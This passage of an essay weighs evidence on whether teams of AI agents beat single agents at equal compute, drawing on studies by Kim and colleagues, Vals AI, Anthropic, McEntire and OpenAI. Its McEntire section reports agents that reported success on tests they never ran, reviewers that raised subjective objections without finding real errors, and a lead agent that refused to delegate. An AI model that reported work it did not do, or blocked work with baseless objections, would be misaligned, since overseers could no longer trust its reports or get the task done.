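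Weaker members do less harm to a list of ideas than to a vote, because the team can discard their bad suggestions and keep the good ones, provided it can tell which are good. *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* reports that people who choose among their own ideas prefer feasible ones to original ones. Models may not choose better. Jiang and colleagues found that models' ratings of responses matched people's ratings less well when people's tastes differed. A mixed team could therefore produce an unusual idea and still choose a conventional one.

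## One agent or a team at the same cost

A developer can spend the money for extra team members on a single agent instead, by letting it reason for longer or by running it several times and taking a vote. If a team uses five times as many tokens as one agent and scores higher, the extra tokens may account for the whole gain. A matched-compute comparison rules this out by giving the single agent and the team the same budget, in tokens or money. When all the members are copies of one model, a single copy is both the average and the best member, so the comparison also shows whether the team beats its best member.

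### More attempts, more thinking or more agents

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine published studies to see how much the baseline matters. Teams had beaten a single attempt by one agent in 123 cases, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the baseline was several separate attempts combined by a fixed rule, such as a majority vote. Across all the comparisons with repeated attempts or a similar budget, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average. Several of the studies tested debates on questions with short answers, which are easy to put to a vote. The average is weaker evidence about long projects such as writing a program, where separate attempts produce different results that can't be combined by majority vote.

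A comparison can be informative even when the single agent and the team use different amounts of compute. If the team beats a single agent that used at least as much, its gain can't come from compute alone. The team has no advantage if a single agent does at least as well with no more compute. *Debate or Vote* reports a result of this second kind. A vote among the answers that began each debate used less compute than the full two-round debate, yet scored 3.1 points higher on average. The same debates scored 4.5 points higher than a single answer.

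Five agents that debate cost much more than five separate answers, because each agent also reads what the others wrote. If K agents answer in T rounds and read the previous round's messages each time, one debate uses as many tokens as

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate answers, where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one attempt. Suppose the question takes 100 tokens and an answer 300, so r is 0.75. Five agents that answer twice then use as many tokens as 25 separate answers. However, models usually charge less for reading than for writing. If a written token costs five times as much as one the model reads, the same debate costs only as much as about 14 separate answers. So a comparison that matches tokens may not match money.

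Information theory also gives a reason to expect one agent to do well. According to the data processing inequality, processing a message can't add information about the answer that the message lacked. An agent that reads another agent's summary of some documents therefore can't learn more from it than from the documents themselves. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, conclude that one agent uses a fixed reasoning budget better than a team does, provided it makes perfect use of everything in its context. They tested three families of models on questions that require several facts in sequence, and single agents matched or beat teams with the same reasoning budget.

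The condition about context matters because real models can lose track of a long text. Tran and Kiela predict that teams become competitive when this happens, or when they use more compute. Under the theorem, a team could also benefit if its members start with different information, as in a hidden profile, but they still have to use it. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave an open model hidden profiles with four options, debating agents did worse than random guessing and worse than agents that received messages with unrelated content.

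### Where teams gained and lost

The largest comparison of agent teams with single agents is by Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT, who first published *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* in December 2025 and later revised it. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team:

- **Independent agents** work separately, and a program joins their outputs together.
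- **A lead agent** divides the work and checks what comes back.
- **Debating agents** exchange messages as equals.
- **A hybrid team** has a lead agent, but its members can also message one another.

One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, benchmark and structure. These are the average results, with each team's change given relative to the single agent's score:

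| Task | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Lead agent, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | Debate, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| Office tasks with 16 software tools | 62.9% | Debate, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Lead agent, −19.2% |
| Fixing bugs in real software | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
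| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

The 80.8% gain in financial analysis is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%. In such a team, one agent could look at news and regulation, another at company filings and a third at the effect on the business, before the lead agent combined their findings. A single agent went through the same sources one after another and covered less.

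In Minecraft, there was no work to divide among agents. A single agent made a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the item. In a team with a lead agent, the lead had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although the recipe took one step to look up and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the other two used up part of the team's budget.

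The results for bug fixing and command-line work are less certain because each combination of model and structure attempted only 20 tasks. A single score could easily be off by 20 points. The averages over eight models are more reliable, but a one-point difference between them means little.

It's also unclear how closely Kim and colleagues matched the number of tokens used. They limited the total number of steps and report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial for every structure. But teams with a lead agent succeeded about as often as single agents and had only 21.5 successes per 1,000 tokens, compared with 67.7 for single agents, which implies that the teams used about three times as many tokens. The two figures may count different kinds of tokens. If the teams did use more, the Minecraft losses are still evidence against teams, because the single agents did better with fewer tokens.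 But some of the teams' gain in financial analysis could have come from the extra tokens.

Kim and colleagues also varied the number of agents and mixed strong models with weak ones. They argue that a fixed budget leaves each agent too little room to reason once a team has more than three or four members. The limit varies by model, though, since teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. In mixed teams with a lead agent, strong subagents under a weak lead did better than weak subagents under a strong lead. For Anthropic's models, strong subagents under a weak lead also beat a team of only strong models, 42% to 32%. But across a wider set of combinations, mixed teams with a lead agent scored 12.6 points below teams of only the stronger model.

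### The 45% rule

Kim and colleagues' best-known finding is that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. The figure comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all 260 results. In that formula, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236b

where b is how far the single agent's score lies above the average, in standard deviations. The effect is zero when b is 0.17, which they convert to a score of about 45%. Below that, more agents help, and above it they hurt.

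A strong agent has less to gain from a team. If it already solves 90% of the tasks, it can improve by at most 10 points, and the team still has to spend effort on coordination. It may also have more to lose, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows with a simple model of debate. Suppose each round corrects 20% of the agents that are wrong and misleads 15% of those that are right. If 40% start out right, the share that is right rises by 6 points after one round (0.6 × 20% minus 0.4 × 15%). If 80% start out right, it falls by 8 points. The break-even point here is 20/(20 + 15), or 57%. It depends entirely on how well the agents tell good arguments from bad ones, so there is no reason for it to be 45% in general.

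The averages in the table only partly fit the rule. Single agents were above the threshold on office tasks, yet debating teams did better. On command-line tasks, single agents were below the threshold, but the best kind of team beat them by less than a point. The rule fits the results for individual models better. Kim and colleagues report that it was right for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark in bug fixing and command-line work.

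The statistical evidence for the threshold is also weaker than it looks. The 0.040 is so uncertain that its true value could be negative. The term with the 0.236, which makes extra agents less useful as the single agent's score rises, didn't stay significant when Kim and colleagues corrected for testing many effects, or when they corrected for having only six benchmarks. They call the threshold their most robust finding because the single agent's score itself stayed significant after both corrections. That result only means that systems score higher on tasks where a single agent does well, which would be true whether or not teams help.

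*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, describes the threshold as a practical selection rule, not a universal principle. That is a reasonable way to use it. A developer whose single agent already does well should expect less from a team, but shouldn't treat 44% and 46% differently.

### What an R² of 0.37 can predict

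The regression has an R² of 0.373 on results that Kim and colleagues did not use to fit it. R² is the share of the variation in scores that a formula accounts for, from 0 for a formula that always predicts the average to 1 for a perfect one. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, always predicting the average gives a typical error of 20 points, and an R² of 0.373 reduces that to 20 × √(1 − 0.373), or about 16 points. That is too imprecise for a developer to predict what a particular team will score.

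Most of this accuracy has little to do with teamwork. A simpler formula that used the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, but no measures of how the agents coordinated, reached an R² of 0.360. The full formula's R² was only 0.013 higher, a small difference compared with the standard deviation of 0.170 between held-back sets.

The formula does much better at choosing a structure. It picked the best of the five for 87% of held-back combinations, compared with 20% for random choice. A formula can rank the structures correctly even if it gets every score wrong by the same amount. But the held-back results came from the same six benchmarks. Once results from eight models show that teams do badly at Minecraft, it is easy to predict the same for a ninth. When Kim and colleagues left out a whole benchmark, the formula had trouble predicting its scores. So it can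 help someone who wants to use a new model on a familiar kind of task, but it offers little help with an unfamiliar one.

### Did errors grow 17-fold?

In Kim and colleagues' tests, single agents failed on 53.4% of the tasks, teams with a lead agent on 53.7%, and independent teams on 63.0%, which is 1.2 times the single-agent rate. They also report that errors grew 17.2-fold among independent agents and 4.4-fold under a lead agent, but those figures don't compare how often the systems failed.

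The larger numbers come from the agents' transcripts, where Kim and colleagues used token counts to estimate how much extra work coordination failures had caused. This estimate may be useful for finding waste, but it doesn't measure how much less reliable a team is. In their regression, it had no significant effect on scores by itself, but it was associated with lower scores on tasks where a single agent already did well. That association stayed significant after they corrected for having only six benchmarks.

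The independent teams also had an unusual handicap because the program joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. A correct answer from two agents therefore couldn't outweigh a mistake by the third. The teams' poor results are evidence against combining unchecked work, but we can't infer much from them about voting, which did better than debate in other experiments.

A lead agent seems to catch some mistakes. Single agents failed to use something established earlier in the task in 16% to 25% of their work, compared with 8% for teams with a lead agent. But these teams had the same overall success rate as single agents, so on average they lost elsewhere what they gained from checking.

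### Fifty web applications

Newer models give a clearer picture of what a team costs. In October 2026, Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams of GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on building 50 complete web applications. The lead agent could hand parts of the work to as many as five subagents at once. Automated testers then clicked through each application, and its score was the share of tests it passed. The company, which specializes in benchmarks, ran each setup once, at two levels of reasoning effort:

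| Model and effort | Setup | Score | Cost per application | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol, medium | One agent | 77.6% | $1.22 | 12 min |
| | Team | 84.9% | $3.07 | 12 min |
| Sol, maximum | One agent | 89.0% | $4.82 | 38 min |
| | Team | 90.4% | $8.54 | 28 min |
| Opus, medium | One agent | 91.5% | $4.08 | 20 min |
| | Team | 91.2% | $9.10 | 27 min |
| Opus, maximum | One agent | 89.8% | $23.77 | 75 min |
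| | Team | 93.2% | $122 | 174 min |

Teams cost between 1.8 and 5.1 times as much as a single agent at the same effort. Only the 7.3-point gain for Sol at medium effort was statistically significant (p = 0.005), and it would remain so after correcting for four comparisons. Teams may also have helped in the other comparisons. For Opus at maximum effort, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 8.3.

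Sol's gain from teamwork shrinks or disappears when the cost is the same. The team scored 84.9% for $3.07, while Sol working alone scored 77.6% for $1.22 and 89.0% for $4.82. No single agent cost exactly $3.07, so its score at that price has to be estimated. A straight line between the two single-agent results gives 83.5%, and assuming that each doubling of spending adds the same number of points gives 85.3%. The team's score is between these estimates, so it did about as well as one agent might have done for the same money. Another option would have been to run the $1.22 agent twice, for $2.44 in total, and keep the better application, if an automatic test could identify it.

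The team was faster, however, taking 12 minutes while a single agent at maximum effort took 38. Someone waiting for the result might prefer the team even if its score per dollar is no better. Groups of people were similarly quicker on complex room assignments but did not find better solutions than their best member.

Choosing a better model raised the score more than adding agents did. A single Opus agent at medium effort scored 91.5% and cost $4.08. It outscored both of Sol's teams and cost less than half as much as the more expensive one. Comparing a team only with its best member may therefore leave out the best available single agent, which may not be on the team.

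Most of the extra money was spent on reading, because every subagent has its own copy of the specification and its own working notes, and the software sends all of this to the model again at each step. At maximum effort, Opus's subagents read a median of 224 million stored tokens per application, compared with 55 million for the single agent. Vals AI also found that Sol's lead agent divided the work within minutes and let the parts proceed in parallel. Opus's lead agent usually wrote an agreement on how the parts should fit together, then sent out builders and testers in successive waves, so Opus's teams took longer than one agent.

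The 45% rule applies only to success measured the way Kim and colleagues measured it. Sol passed 77.6% of the tests alone, so by the rule it shouldn't have gained from a team. But the two percentages aren't really comparable, because passing most tests is easier than completing a whole application without a fault.

### Looking for flaws together or apart

In Anthropic's search for security flaws, described earlier, the 45 cooperating agents used 27 million tokens to find 266 flaws, and the independent agents used 6.5 million to find 21. The team used about 100,000 tokens per flaw and the independent agents about 310,000, which makes the team look about three times as efficient.

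But roughly half of the flaws the team found were outside the core of each program, and the independent agents had instructions to stay inside it. If we count only the flaws in the core but still include all the team's tokens, the team used about 200,000 tokens per flaw. The remaining gap could be due to chance, since the independent agents found so few flaws, or to where the agents looked first.

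The independent agents found 21 flaws, nine of which the team had missed. If those 21 are typical of the flaws in the core, the team had found a bit more than half of all the flaws there. That is consistent with the team still finding new flaws at a steady rate when it stopped. A company that wants to find as many flaws as possible may do better to run both searches than to choose one.

The model made a much bigger difference than the method. These figures are for Mythos Preview, while a team of 45 Opus 4.8 agents with the same instructions found 41 flaws.

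Anthropic expects that cooperating agents will eventually outperform independent ones, because some of them built tools and specialized in certain kinds of flaw. Testing this would require giving the independent agents the same 27 million tokens and letting them search all the code. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that a team can choose where to look at least as well as the researchers did, but not that its members helped one another.

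### One task, four organizations

The boldest claim about agent teams is that they fail for the same reasons as human bureaucracies, and that better models won't help. McEntire (2026), in *The Organizational Physics of Multi-Agent AI*, based it on an experiment with four ways of organizing agents. Jeremy McEntire, an engineering manager, described the design in Pulse 2.0's *Interview With Jeremy McEntire About The Organizational Physics Of Multi-Agent AI*. Each organization used the same model and had up to $50 to build the server side of an application, made up of seven connected services. McEntire had fixed a 28-point scoring scheme beforehand. With the percentages from GEN, a biotechnology magazine, converted to points, the results were as follows:

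| Organization | Score out of 28 | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 28 | Nothing |
| A lead agent with workers | 18 | The lead agent refused to delegate |
| Eight agents that coordinate through shared files | 9 | The services didn't fit together |
| A chain of specialists with reviews between stages | 0 | It planned and never wrote any code |

In an earlier trial of such a chain, reviewers made 69 subjective objections but identified no verifiable errors. Nine testing stages reported success without running any tests. McEntire had built in six safeguards against this kind of behaviour.

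The comparison has only one task and one score for each organization, and accounts of it disagree. GEN describes 28 separate programming tasks, which would make the sample look larger than it was. In *Your Agentic AI Is Recreating the Meetings It Was Supposed to Replace*, McEntire writes that the chain spent its entire $50 on planning, but he told Pulse 2.0 that it had spent $1.90. If the lower figure is right, the organizations had the same spending limit but didn't spend similar amounts, and the chain scored zero after stopping early, not after wasting a full budget.

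In the second row of the table, the lead agent doesn't delegate, so it is working more or less alone, yet it scored ten points less than the single agent. Something other than communication between agents must have caused much of that difference. It could have been the instructions or chance, and if chance can change a score by ten points, the gap between 18 and 9 is weak evidence too.

McEntire supports the claim about better models with a calculation. When every agent talks to every other, coordination takes up 25.5% of the work with three agents and 69.4% with fifteen. McEntire reports exactly the same shares at every level of model ability. Real measurements rarely agree so perfectly, so the shares probably come from a formula that doesn't include ability. Experiments with other models suggest that ability does matter. For example, Anthropic's newer models merged changes that older ones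 abandoned, and Mythos 5 shared information far better than its predecessors.

McEntire also uses the data processing inequality to argue that a specification loses detail at every stage and that no later stage can recover it. This is true when each agent sees only what the previous one wrote. Developers can avoid the loss by letting every agent read the original specification, as the subagents in the web application test did, but the extra reading adds to the cost.

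It is harder to say whether the dysfunction is structural. McEntire argues that it must be, because no people were involved. But McEntire also says that AI learned these habits from the writings of dysfunctional organizations, which would make them a product of training. Different training could remove a learned habit, but not a problem caused by the structure itself. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, makes a more modest case. It sorts the failures in a catalogue of 1,642 agent transcripts and finds that nearly all of them fit problems that any organization has to solve, such as dividing up work. These categories are broad enough to fit most failures, so the finding shows that agents and people face the same problems, but not that they fail for the same reasons.

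McEntire's practical advice, which is more cautious than the theory, is to start with the simplest arrangement and add coordination only when there is evidence that it helps.

### Taking subagents out again

Developers' enthusiasm for teams grew in June 2025, when Anthropic explained how it had built a research tool with a lead agent and subagents. Willison (2025), a programmer who had been sceptical, wrote that the explanation had won him over. Virani (2026), in *Opponent Shaping, Steganography and the rise of Multi-Agent Systems*, still cites Anthropic's main result, that the team outperformed a single agent by 90.2%. But Anthropic gave the team more computation than the single agent, so the figure combines the benefits of teamwork and extra computation.

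By October 2026, Anthropic was also advising some developers to use fewer subagents and instead give one agent instructions and tools as it needs them (*When to fold subagents into your main agent loop*). This can improve quality while reducing cost and waiting time. The advice implies that some existing teams have more agents than they need, not that a single agent is usually better.

Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) suggests why that would happen. The software around a model reflects assumptions about what the model can't do alone, and those assumptions go out of date. A developer may have added a subagent because an older model lost track of long documents. Once a newer model can handle long documents itself, the subagent only adds messages and cost.

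Subagents are still useful when a side task would fill up the main agent's context. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is writing a new feature and needs to know how an existing service checks who is logged in. A subagent can read the dozens of files involved and return a short answer. Tran and Kiela's argument allows for a team to do better in this situation, because a single agent would have to reason with a cluttered context. The subagent mainly helps manage the main agent's memory, which requires little coordination.

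### Ten thousand agents on one proof

All these teams are much smaller than the one that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a group of about 10,000 agents proved that it can. The agents ran an unreleased model and could talk within their group. They found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. They wrote around 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in a form that a computer could check.

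Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The tokens used on Navier–Stokes would account for $6.5 million of that. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports a consistent figure, the "millions of dollars" that OpenAI executives mentioned to reporters.

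Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours do about 100 years of work, which one agent couldn't have done in any useful time. Even if most of that work was redundant, the team would have been worth having. By Toby Ord's estimate for smaller teams, 10,000 agents do about as well as one agent with 100 to 630 times as many tokens as each of them. If that holds at this scale, a single agent would have needed between one and six years. Virani argues more generally that developers use teams because nobody can wait for one agent to explore everything in turn.

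A fairer baseline would be 10,000 agents that never talk to each other. A computer can check proofs, so such a group can reach its at-least-one-correct score. If each agent had one chance in 10,000 of finding the proof alone, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 63%. OpenAI didn't report this comparison, so nobody knows how much the 2.7 million messages contributed. They probably helped if the proof needed ideas from several agents, as in Lorge and Solomon's two-stage puzzles.

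People also did some of the coordinating, so the result is evidence for a large team with human managers, not for 10,000 agents organizing themselves. OpenAI's staff told different groups of agents to try to prove or disprove that flows stay smooth. After about 100 agents had solved the related problem for Euler's equations in some 50 hours, the staff moved agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Later they used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. They also switched the agents to a better version of the model partway through.

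The origin of the approach is also disputed. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on the problem, and Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI learned of their progress and adopted their method. Scientific American reported that the Navier–Stokes proof follows a similar method. OpenAI acknowledges that a rumour prompted its effort but denies that its staff or agents saw the pair's work before it was public. The dispute doesn't affect the comparison between one agent and a team, since a single agent could have used the same method.

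The Euler problem would be more practical for testing what communication adds. A hundred agents working for 50 hours use 5,000 agent-hours, compared with 880,000 for Navier–Stokes. OpenAI could run the same model on the problem again, without access to the published solutions, and have agents exchange messages in half of the groups and work alone in the other half.
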